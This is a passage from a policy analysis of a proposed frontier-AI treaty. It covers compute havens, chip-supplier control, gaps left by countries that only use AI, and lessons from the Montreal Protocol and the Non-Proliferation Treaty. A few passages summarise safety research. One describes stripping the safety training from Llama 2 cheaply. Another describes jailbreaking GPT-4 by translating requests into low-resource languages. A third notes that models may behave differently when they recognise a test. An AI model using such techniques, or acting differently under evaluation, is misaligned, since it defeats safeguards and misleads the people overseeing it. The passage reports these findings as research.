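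Chip supply is the tightest limit on havens. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC needs, and three companies dominate the specialised memory the chips use. A haven with no ally in this chain would have no new chips to rent out.

### Could suppliers police havens alone?

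Hosts' signatures may be unnecessary if a few companies control the chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team supports much of this argument. It says a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could deny non-parties chips and chip-making equipment, and check that nobody outside the coalition used its clusters remotely. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a non-party's stock would gradually lose value. The team still wants countries with many chips to join, and would use trade incentives and, if necessary, sanctions to bring them in.

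November's events support the idea that suppliers can move quickly. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia had begun its own policing before the American rule appeared, requiring its overseas partners to get 51 percent of their business from outside China. That leaves up to 49 percent for Chinese customers, which in a 100 MW data centre is enough for the 45 MW run.

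Chips are harder to police once they have been exported. The main threat against an operator that ignores the American rule is the loss of future chips, which matters little if it already has all the chips it wants. Without the host government's help, a supplier cannot enter the building, read the customer list or turn off the power. Stephen Wu's tenant in Shenzhen could keep using the chips until someone in Malaysia cut off its access.

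Smuggling weakens supplier control further, though the known cases are small or disputed. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a deal for 32 servers with banned chips, but Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips each, the servers would supply about 2 percent of the computing power in the 45 MW example. China Money Network repeats a larger allegation that DeepSeek built a model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and carried into China. Nvidia called smuggling of that kind far-fetched.

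Falling compute needs are the most serious problem for supplier control. If they keep falling threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in three years and 400 in four, which is below the American rule's threshold of 750. Chip failures would not offset this. Even if a tenth of a haven's chips failed every year, the rest could train 2.7 times as many models as the whole stock could a year earlier. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that better algorithms could cancel out the coalition's advantage but thinks that a country with little compute would need many years to develop them. It would take that long only if the research ban also works in richer countries, because a haven can use published methods as well as its own.

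Supplier control also requires the suppliers to agree. China makes its own AI chips, and Garcia Herrero puts two of the leading ones 55 to 75 percent below the H100 in performance. A haven would need between 71,000 and 129,000 of them for the 90-day run. A determined host could manage that, but China is unlikely to spare so many while its own developers are short of chips. China could close this source if it joined the treaty, but otherwise it could decide for itself which havens to supply.

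American policy is also too unstable to substitute for a treaty. Washington announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, abandoned it in May, loosened the rules for one of Nvidia's older chips in 2026 and then imposed the November rule. Garcia Herrero expects the rule's future to depend on talks before the US–China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. By contrast, the superintelligence draft would require a host that wanted to leave to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters.

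A host's signature would therefore add most for old chips, smuggled chips and clusters too small for an exporter to notice, where suppliers have the least control. The host government can inspect customs records, electricity use and company registers without anyone's permission, and it can compel an operator to answer questions. Whether it would use those powers against a paying tenant depends partly on the rent it would lose, which is H in the signing condition.

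## What is lost if countries that only use AI stay out?

A country that uses AI but has few data centres cannot become a compute haven, because it has nowhere to train a frontier model. Malaysia could become one if it stayed out of a treaty, but Nigeria could not. Nigeria's absence would do other harm, some of it only to Nigerians and some to people in other countries.

If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine in Hausa, or a bank's software turns down good borrowers in Kano, only Nigerians are harmed. Nigeria can deal with such harm by passing its own law, so it needs a treaty only if the treaty brings tests, staff or money that it lacks. Many governments lack these. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence warned in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that developing countries are especially vulnerable to misuse because they have little capacity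 to limit it. Fewer than a third of them have a national AI strategy, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

### Undercutting companies that follow the rules

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that members of a safety agreement ban imports of AI services developed in countries that haven't joined, so that outsiders can't undercut companies that pay for audits, security and delays. The ban would protect those companies' sales in member countries, but in Nigeria they would still compete with companies that don't follow the rules, unless Nigeria signed too.

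Price is probably the smaller part of the problem. An audit costs the same however many customers a model has, so a company that spent $100m a year on compliance and served 500 million people would spend 20 cents a year per customer. Quality would matter more, at least under the superintelligence draft, because companies outside the regime could release a better model every few months while companies in member states could not.

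Sales in unregulated markets could also pay for an outsider's next training run. The 10^26 run in the previous section would take about 13,000 B300 chips for 90 days, or 28 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $200m at late November's rental prices. If a developer charges $5 a month and spends half of that on running the service, it keeps $30 a year from each customer. It would then need 6.7 million customers, about 3 percent of Nigeria's population, to cover the run in a year. Staff and failed experiments would multiply the bill, so one such market might not be enough, but several would be.

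Nobody seems to have documented a developer escaping a frontier AI treaty by selling to countries that stayed out, which is unsurprising because no such treaty exists. It would also require a capable developer outside the treaty. If the United States and China had both signed, Nigerians could not buy a frontier model from a non-party until a developer moved to a country outside the treaty or another country caught up. If only one of the two had signed, the other's companies could sell to every market that stayed out, and it would matter a great deal if large markets were among them.

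### Services barred in one country and sold in another

Companies already switch features off in some countries and leave them on in others. In January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. On 14 January, Musk's social network X, where most people use Grok, announced that it had stopped all users from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes. But it blocked users from generating such images from scratch only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted by DW. The next day, the Associated Press could still produce pictures of people in bikinis from a free account in California (Kurtenbach 2026, *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*).

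An image made legally in one country can hurt someone in a country that bans it. For example, a man abroad can make a picture of a woman in Jakarta and post it where her colleagues will see it. Users in Jakarta can also get around a block with a VPN, which makes their computer appear to be in another country. Karryl Trajano, a researcher in Singapore, warns that national bans could push harmful content into less-regulated spaces (Trajano 2026, *Grok*, on Southeast Asia's response).

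Fraud crosses borders more easily still. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2024 that scams had cost victims in East and Southeast Asia $18bn to $37bn the year before. Gangs ran many of them from guarded compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Mentions of deepfakes aimed at criminal groups had risen by more than 600 percent on the online platforms that the office monitored. But the gangs chose these countries for their weak policing and corrupt protection, with little sign that they cared about AI law. If Myanmar signed an AI treaty, that would not close compounds its police cannot or will not enter.

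Hackers do not need a market with lax rules either. In November 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but that evidently did not keep the group out. The company did notice the attacks and closed the accounts.

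### What changes when the weights are public

Anthropic could close those accounts because Claude's weights stay on computers that it controls or rents. Some developers instead release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer has no accounts to close and cannot recall the model, no matter which treaties Nigeria signs.

Safeguards on such a model are also easy to remove. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish stripped the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with one graphics processor and less than $200. Today's largest open models would cost more to alter, but the method is the same. Open models may also be less safe before anyone alters them. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that researchers who track how leading models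 behave as autonomous agents found wide differences, with open-weight models faring worst.

The UN panel nevertheless recommends open-weight models as one way for countries to build their own AI. In a capacity-building brief published on 22 November 2026, it advised governments to consider adapting these models to local needs with rented compute and carefully chosen local data. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported that the panel also said countries could avoid many AI risks this way. The advice is sound for a country's own use. If a health ministry in Accra adapts a public model to answer questions in Twi, the model does not become easier to misuse. But the ministry's choice has no effect on what other people do with their copies.

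A treaty can control open weights only before their release, by binding the developer. A country that has followed the panel's advice has a reason to stay out, because a treaty that stopped companies from publishing stronger models would end the country's free upgrades. That loss would count toward C, the cost of complying.

### Accidents that nobody reports

Countries that do not investigate AI accidents cannot warn others about them. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, cited World Bank figures that count 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams deal with events such as cybersecurity breaches. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most have no team.

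Suppose a faulty medical chatbot causes ten accidents a month worldwide, and investigators need twenty reports to recognise the pattern. If every country reported its accidents, this would take two months. If only 40 percent of the accidents happened in countries that report, it would take five. No documented case shows an AI accident recurring elsewhere because a country did not report the first one, but such a case would be hard to find because the first accident would be missing from the record.

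If countries that only use AI do not report faults, some would never come to light because they appear only in those countries' languages. The panel's November brief concluded that AI performs substantially worse in many under-represented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little written material, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. This happens mainly because of the training data. The languages of poorer countries are scarce online, as the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* explains, and developers train on only a fraction of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the problem affects languages from Africa's to Caribbean creoles, but that more than 1,000 languages already have foundations to build on (allAfrica,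 2026).

Weak AI safeguards in a language such as Zulu also endanger people who don't speak it. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. An attacker who could try several such languages got past the safeguards 79 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent in English.

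Newer models are not always easier to break in low-resource languages, those with little written material to train on. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages, separating each model's general robustness from the difficulty of the request and of the language. Twenty-two of the 61 were easier to break in English than in low-resource languages. Gaps between languages on particular requests were widest for subjects such as theft and weapons, and some of the most extreme came from bad translations. The panel's wording, "some low-resource languages", is still accurate, but finding out which languages are weak in a given model requires testing them.

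### Why local tests would help a regime

In July, the panel noted that government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share, according to Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them*. Developers have little commercial reason to test their models closely in Wolof. A government that ran tests with its own native speakers would produce results that no developer had selected.

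Local questions are also less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Models now score almost perfectly on many standard tests, and the panel observed that testers increasingly keep their questions private. A question that a nurse in Dakar writes in everyday Wolof has probably never appeared online. Such questions would not stop models from recognising a test and behaving differently during it, which is another problem the panel raised.

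Testing across many languages is feasible. UNESCO and University College London put questions about climate science to as many as 33 models in 13 languages, allAfrica (2026) reported in November. The best models answered most of the questions correctly but often abandoned established facts when a user disagreed. Tests for help with biological weapons would be harder to divide among countries, because they need specialists and some of the questions are dangerous. A small country could translate the harmless parts and check the translations, and a national safety institute with the right experts could run the rest.

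### Blocking a service

Governments that build no AI can still cut a company off from customers. Indonesia blocked Grok over the sexualised images on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's regulator had already asked X for stronger safeguards. In a statement quoted by Marketing-Interactive, it complained that X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied on users to report abuse and did not address risks in the tool's design. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. According to Trajano, all three could move quickly because they already had the legal powers and technical means from blocking pornography, gambling and illegal sales.

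The first two blocks each ended within about three weeks. Malaysia restored access after X confirmed extra safeguards, which the regulator did not specify. Indonesia conditionally let Grok return on 1 February after X gave a written commitment that officials said they would keep checking, according to the Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X said it had strengthened technical safeguards, limited some features, tightened enforcement and set up incident response procedures, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026).

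It is hard to say how much of this the blocks achieved. xAI had restricted its image tools to paying users before Indonesia acted, and Britain's regulator, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its global revenue, opened an investigation in the same week (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The written commitment is the clearest result of Indonesia's own action. Italy's 2023 case is a cleaner test because its privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT almost alone. OpenAI withdrew the service there and restored it four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check.

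Blocks can be narrower than this. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the Swedish government stopped staff from using two chatbots on their work computers, without affecting anyone else's access. Barbados wants buyers to have a contractual right to cut off a model. In any of these cases, a bigger market has more leverage, and several markets acting together have even more.

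### Consumer protection or frontier safety?

Most of the harm that governments have acted on so far is a matter for ordinary law. Indonesia did not need a treaty on frontier AI to protect women from fake nudes, and a country does not need one to get accurate medical chatbots or honest lending software. Police cooperation would do more against online fraud than compute thresholds would. Putting all of this into a treaty would make it longer and slower to negotiate without making a catastrophe less likely.

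A few of the gaps these countries would leave matter more for frontier safety. A safeguard that fails in Zulu could let someone in any country get help with a weapon, and an accident report from Lagos could reveal a fault in a model used worldwide. Countries that buy from a developer outside the regime could fund the training that members have given up. The loss would be serious mainly if several big markets, such as Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil, all stayed out.

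The same office could serve both purposes. If it can test a chatbot in Javanese, take complaints and order internet providers to block a service, it could also order them to block a model that had failed a treaty's audit. That would keep Indonesians from using the model, but it would not stop an AI agent on a server in Virginia from breaking into a bank in Jakarta.

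## How did the Montreal Protocol bring in developing countries?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that were once used in aerosol sprays, foam and most refrigerators. They destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields people and crops from ultraviolet light. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used to fight fires. The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. When its members met in London in June 1990, it had 60, and neither China nor India had joined.

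India's delegate told the 1990 London meeting that the protocol's 1987 text discriminated against developing countries, according to the *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), published by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office. The text gave poor countries ten extra years to comply but capped their use of ozone-depleting chemicals at 0.3 kg per person a year. Americans were using more than 1 kg each, and would still have used about twice the poor countries' limit after cutting that in half. Poor countries also feared having to pay whatever price was set by the few rich-country companies developing substitutes. The 1987 version of *Article 5*, also published by the Secretariat, did not set up a fund to help them. Members promised only to "facilitate" aid and access to alternatives.

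China and India used few CFCs in 1990, but both expected to build many refrigerators. At 0.3 kg per person, their 1.95 billion people could have used 585,000 tonnes a year, more than half of world use in the late 1980s. This could have undone much of what the protocol's members achieved, so the members had good reason to pay China and India to join.

### The terms offered in London

The London meeting kept the ten-year delay and tightened the limits. Rich members had to stop using CFCs by 2000 and poor ones by 2010. Under the amended *Article 5*, a developing country qualified for the delay if it used less than 0.3 kg per head when it joined or at any time before 1999. Its starting level for later cuts was its average use in 1995–97 or 0.3 kg per head, whichever was lower. China could therefore expand its use for most of the 1990s. One developing country outside the treaty complained that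 it used too much per head to qualify and so fell between the two groups.

The London Amendment also strengthened the ban on trade with non-parties. Members already had to stop importing CFCs and halons from them. The original *Article 4* barred only developing members from exporting the chemicals to non-parties, while the amended version barred every member from 1 January 1993. Members also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing them from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the bans by proving that it met the treaty's limits, but then it would bear the cost of compliance anyway.

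The trade ban increases X in the signing condition, where X is the loss a country avoids by joining. The threat was serious for a country that imported its CFCs or sold refrigerators to members. It was weaker against China and India, which made their own CFCs and sold most of their refrigerators at home.

For developing countries, the larger change was the Multilateral Fund, which raised S, the side payment. *Article 10* requires the fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing members, meaning the extra costs of complying. Rich members pay into it according to the UN's scale of dues, and the money must come on top of other aid. The Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference for the Interim Multilateral Fund* set its first three-year budget at $160m, which could rise by up to $80m as more countries joined. The terms did not name China or India, but Richard Benedick, the chief American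 negotiator of the 1987 treaty, explains in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the extra $80m was meant for them. That was about 4 cents per citizen. The open-ended promise to pay the costs of compliance was probably worth far more to them than the first budget.

India also wanted its duties tied to funding, so the amended Article 5 acknowledges that poor members' ability to comply "will depend upon" finance and the transfer of technology. A country that cannot meet its limits because that help has fallen short can notify the Ozone Secretariat. Nobody can then start non-compliance proceedings against it until the members next meet, and the members can extend that protection. The clause gives poor countries a defence if rich ones fail to pay, but it does not cancel their duties.

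At the end of the meeting, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992.

### Who controls the fund?

An Executive Committee of seven rich and seven poor countries decides which projects to fund. If it cannot reach consensus, the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* require a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. When all fourteen members vote, ten must agree, with at least four from each group.

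The way the fund is run was a compromise. In London, several poor countries wanted the members to run it through a committee, while one major donor wanted the World Bank to finance the investments. The World Bank became one of four agencies that carry out projects, alongside the UN's environment, development and industrial development bodies, but the committee kept control of the budget. China was on the committee by 1995, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/7*, and India by 1996, under *Decision VII/27*. A country with little stake in frontier AI would have far less influence under the superintelligence draft.

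The same donor accepted the fund on condition that it set no precedent for other negotiations. Article 10 includes a milder version of this condition, so a government that asks for an AI fund on these terms can cite the Montreal fund as an example but has no right to the same arrangement.

The Multilateral Fund's initial capital was $240m, made up of the original $160m and the full additional $80m, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). From 1994 to 2023, each three-year budget was between $450m and $573m. By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14bn, and the fund had approved $4.49bn and paid out $3.90bn, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has supported projects in 144 countries.

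In November 2026, the members agreed on $695m for 2027–29, the Ozone Secretariat reported. The panel had estimated the need at $1.23bn to $1.69bn, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Only $360m of the agreed sum is new money, and the other $335m is left over from earlier budgets. In the *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025), the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had blamed underspending for "missed opportunities" to protect the climate.

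### How a factory got its money

Suppose a refrigerator company in Kenya used 60 tonnes of CFCs a year in the mid-1990s. To get money from the fund, it would first go to its government, because the fund spends money only with the recipient country's agreement. The government would include the factory in a national programme, and one of the four agencies would help work out the extra cost of switching to another chemical.

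| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New foaming and cooling equipment | $640,000 |
| Staff training and safety checks | $40,000 |
| Dearer materials during the changeover | $160,000 |
| Savings from the new process | −$60,000 |
| Incremental cost | $780,000 |
| Share of a European owner with 25 percent | −$195,000 |
| Grant | $585,000 |

The figures are invented, but the deductions follow the fund's rules. The fund does not pay for costs that a company recovers through savings, or for the share of a business owned in rich countries. From 1995, the committee also limited the cost per kilogram removed. The limit for household refrigerators was $13.76, and this project would cost $13.00. The committee refused to pay for converting equipment installed after 25 July 1995, because otherwise companies could have built CFC factories to collect grants for converting them.

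The Executive Committee itself would have to approve the project because it costs more than $500,000. The fund's treasurer would then send the money to the agency, which would pay for the equipment as the work went ahead. The company would destroy or disable its old machines, and the agency would report the result to the committee.

Larger countries later received money for national plans covering whole industries. In 2011, the committee granted China $265m to cut its use of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a weaker group of ozone-destroying chemicals, by 2015, according to a UN release republished by the Brazilian environmental group Pick-upau (2011). The fund pays for such plans in instalments and can withhold money if a country misses its targets, which gives governments a reason to keep complying after they join.

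Countries that used small amounts of the chemicals have received $350m, compared with $3.71bn for larger users. Small states joined at little cost, as in the worked example for AI, and most of the cost of removing the chemicals was in the countries that used more of them.

### Money, the trade ban or cheap substitutes?

Researchers still disagree about why every country joined the treaty. Elizabeth DeSombre and Joanne Kauffman, in *The Montreal Protocol Multilateral Fund* (1996), emphasise the fund's part in bringing in developing countries, though they call it only a partial success. The timing supports them in the two most important cases, China and India. Both stayed out before the fund existed, said in London that the new terms had changed their position, and joined within two years.

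Many other developing countries joined before receiving any money. Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, Nigeria, Malaysia and more than a dozen others were already members when the London meeting opened. Some may have been counting on a fund, because the members had begun work on one in 1989.

Barrett gives more weight to the trade ban. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he argues that it made staying out unattractive once enough countries had joined, and that payments made joining acceptable to poor countries. The timing of India's decision fits the ban as well as it fits the fund, since India joined six months before members had to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties. Taiwan is a cleaner test because it could not join the treaty or apply to the fund. It followed the limits anyway, largely to protect its exports.

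Substitutes made both the money and the threat more effective. The American company DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop producing them. As factories in rich countries changed over, a developing country that kept using CFCs risked ending up with outdated equipment and fewer suppliers. But some of the substitutes did not yet exist when governments signed, and Benedick argues that the treaty's targets pushed companies to develop them.

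The rich countries also had an unusually strong reason to act. Barrett cites a 1988 American government study that estimated the United States would gain $1,363bn from cutting CFCs unilaterally, at a cost of $21bn. In his simple model, the benefit b was about 65 times the cost c. The cuts were worthwhile for the United States even if no other country joined, although the benefit was larger if others did.

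Ulrich Wagner's *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016) uses ratification dates to study how one country's decision affected the next. In his model, each government can join now or wait. Another member gives the rest a reason to wait if members' cuts already protect everyone, but a reason to hurry if members shut non-parties out of their markets. Wagner estimates which effect was stronger. However, the dates alone cannot show how much the fund contributed, because after 1990 a developing country that joined both gained access to grants and escaped the trade ban.

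The Kigali Amendment of 2016 makes it a little easier to separate the effect of grants from that of trade bans. It requires members to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), chemicals that replaced CFCs but strongly warm the climate. Its ban on trade with non-parties starts in 2033, but 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026, according to allAfrica. Since grants are already available, these early ratifications suggest that money can attract members before a trade ban takes effect, though governments may be joining early because they know the ban is coming. Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan have still not ratified, although doing so would make them eligible for grants to cut HFCs.

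Developing countries seem to have needed different inducements. Most small users of CFCs joined for a modest benefit, and the trade ban gave exporters a reason to join. China and India had large home markets and their own CFC factories, so the members had to offer them money as well. If CFCs had had no substitutes, that money would have had to compensate them for giving up refrigeration, and no donor would have financed that.

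### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

By 2010, every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, except for a few small exempt uses. Its concentration in the air should have kept falling at a steady or slightly faster rate. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half since 2012. Air samples from remote stations, including one on a Hawaiian volcano, suggested about 13,000 tonnes a year of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the source was probably in the north. Other pollutants that arrived in Hawaii with the CFC-11 pointed to eastern Asia.

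The Environmental Investigation Agency then contacted foam companies in China. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the pollution to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using weather records and measurements from Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, which was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world, so the source of the remainder is uncertain.

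China's government raided factories and tightened inspections, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level. But the fund had already paid for the changeover. In 1999, its Executive Committee agreed to give China $150m to close its CFC factories. Paying one factory to close does not stop someone else from profiting by opening an illegal one, as long as the banned chemical remains cheaper.

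Measuring the air also depends on countries being willing to host monitoring stations. The panel's 2026 report lists ten possible sites for new stations, and in July the Executive Committee agreed to pay for pilot projects, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). In November, however, the full membership could not agree on arrangements with host countries. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that possible hosts were worried about legal liability and control of their data.

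CFC-11 from a hidden factory spreads around the world, so a station in another country can measure it. Nobody could detect an illegal AI training run this way, because the evidence stays in the host country.

### What would the incremental cost of AI safety be?

The Montreal Protocol at first covered eight chemicals, which a laboratory could identify in any sample. Each kilogram had a known use, and engineers could price equipment that did the same job without it. An AI treaty has no comparable unit. A limit on FLOP identifies large training runs, but what a country gives up by obeying it depends on what the banned model could have done.

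Small states with neither large data centres nor large markets would be the easiest to fund. Their main cost is the treaty office, which cost $1m a year in the earlier example. The ozone fund already covers similar costs by financing national ozone offices and training customs officers.

A deployment market would also need people to test models in local languages, investigate accidents and order companies to withdraw unsafe services. If this took 40 staff at $50,000 each, plus $1m for computing and translation, it would cost $3m a year. If an AI fund covered 144 countries, as the ozone fund has, and 30 of them were large deployment markets, it would spend $90m a year on those 30 and $114m on the other 114. The total over three years would be $612m, slightly less than the ozone fund's new budget.

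The fund could estimate the cost of those offices, but it would struggle to estimate the cost of a ban on better models. Under the milder treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, countries would still get the same models after an audit, perhaps a little later and at a slightly higher price. The superintelligence draft offers no substitute for the better models it would rule out, so a government could claim that it had lost an enormous amount of economic growth, and no accountant could disprove it. Refrigerators still keep food cold without CFCs, so the ozone fund never faced such a claim.

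Compute hosts pose a different problem because their costs are easy to express in money but hard to verify. Suppose a host turns away a customer who wanted 9,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, about the number in Moonshot's dropped Indonesian deal if it had run for 90 days. If the chips stood idle for a year, the host would lose about $609m in rent at $7.72 per chip per hour. If an American company rented them for that year at the lower late-November price of $7.19, the host would lose about $42m. The second figure is the incremental cost, as long as there is another customer.

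| Ten hosts, three years, with $10m a year each for compliance | Cost to a fund |
|---|---|
| Another customer rents every chip at the lower price | $1.6bn |
| Every chip stands idle | $18.6bn |

Even the lower figure is more than twice the ozone fund's budget for the next three years, and the higher one is more than three times everything donors have pledged to the fund since 1991. A host would have a strong incentive to say it could not find another customer.

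Paying for lost business has a precedent. The Montreal Protocol's ozone fund compensated China for closing CFC factories and agreed to pay India $82m to do the same. Those closures were one-time events, but a data centre could accept money from developers evading the rules in any later year, and those developers would probably offer more as other hosts signed. An AI fund would therefore need yearly payments that stop when a host breaks the rules, and inspectors who can detect violations. It would also need a cut-off date, like the one the ozone fund set in 1995, so that nobody builds a data centre to collect the compensation.

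## Why did countries without nuclear programmes join the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The ozone treaty attracted poor countries with a fund that covered their costs. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has no such fund, yet it has 191 members, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only UN members that never joined. Most of the 191 had no nuclear programme when they joined and little prospect of one, so they faced a choice much like the one Paraguay would face over an AI treaty.

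In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than 30 have explored acquiring them, but only nine have them today.

### What each side promised

The founding members believed that the spread of nuclear weapons would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war, according to the preamble to the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The treaty recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under Articles II and III, every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards, the accounts and inspections through which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful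 use.

In return, Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members that can help others develop it to do so. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no date. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Article X also set an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

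| Date | Members | Some that had joined since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| March 1970, entry into force | At least 43 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, Ireland, Mexico |
| 1975 | More than 90 | West Germany, Italy, South Korea |
| 1990 | About 140 | Japan, Spain, Saudi Arabia, North Korea |
| April 1995 | 178 | South Africa, China, France, Ukraine, Argentina |
| 2000 | 187 | Chile, Brazil |
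| Since 2015 | 191 | Cuba, Timor-Leste, Palestine |

### Countries with no programme to give up

Nepal and Lesotho could not have built nuclear weapons when they joined the treaty in 1970, so they gave up nothing by promising not to. The main burden of joining was some legal and diplomatic work. Membership brought a modest benefit to any country whose neighbours might one day want a bomb, because the neighbours had to accept inspections too.

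Some countries without nuclear weapons wanted the treaty more than the nuclear powers did. Ireland had campaigned for a non-proliferation treaty at the UN since 1958 and was the first to ratify the NPT. Mexico had already led talks on a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America, and Mexican proposals shaped Articles IV and VI of the NPT.

An AI treaty would reassure such countries less about their neighbours than the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Paraguay has no reason to fear that Bolivia will train a frontier model. The companies it might fear are American and Chinese, and Paraguay's signature would not put them under inspection.

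### Allies, clients and late joiners

Other countries could have built a bomb and had an enemy that gave them a reason to. West Germany signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, and Japan ratified in 1976. The United States protected both, so an attacker risked American nuclear retaliation. Many of their politicians still resented the treaty. Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's former chancellor, compared it to the Morgenthau Plan, a wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

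Protectors could also threaten the states they protected. In 1975, the United States pressed South Korea to give up a French plant for extracting plutonium, and Canada made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor. South Korea ratified that April and dropped the plant the following year. The Soviet Union offered North Korea power reactors if it joined. North Korea did so in 1985, but the reactors never arrived.

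In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union acted like a cartel to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, because the first countries to get the bomb had disrupted the alliances on both sides. The superpowers had to coerce a few countries, which was feasible only because most others complied voluntarily in exchange for the treaty's benefits. Data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply supported the theory's predictions, and Coe and Vaynman infer that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

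An AI treaty could work similarly, with some 150 countries signing voluntarily and the United States and China pressing perhaps ten countries that host compute to join. But American and Soviet cooperation on the Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on their shared fear of third countries. Washington and Beijing mostly fear each other's AI, and neither has yet had serious trouble from an ally's model.

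The late joiners had the most to give up. South Africa, for example, had secretly built six bombs. As the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola, the government dismantled them and joined the treaty in July 1991. It revealed the programme only in 1993.

Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its soil, although Moscow controlled their launch codes. Ukraine joined the treaty in December 1994 in return for fuel for its power stations and assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that they would respect its borders. The assurances did not oblige them to defend Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, so any government now weighing a security promise has reason to ask who will enforce it.

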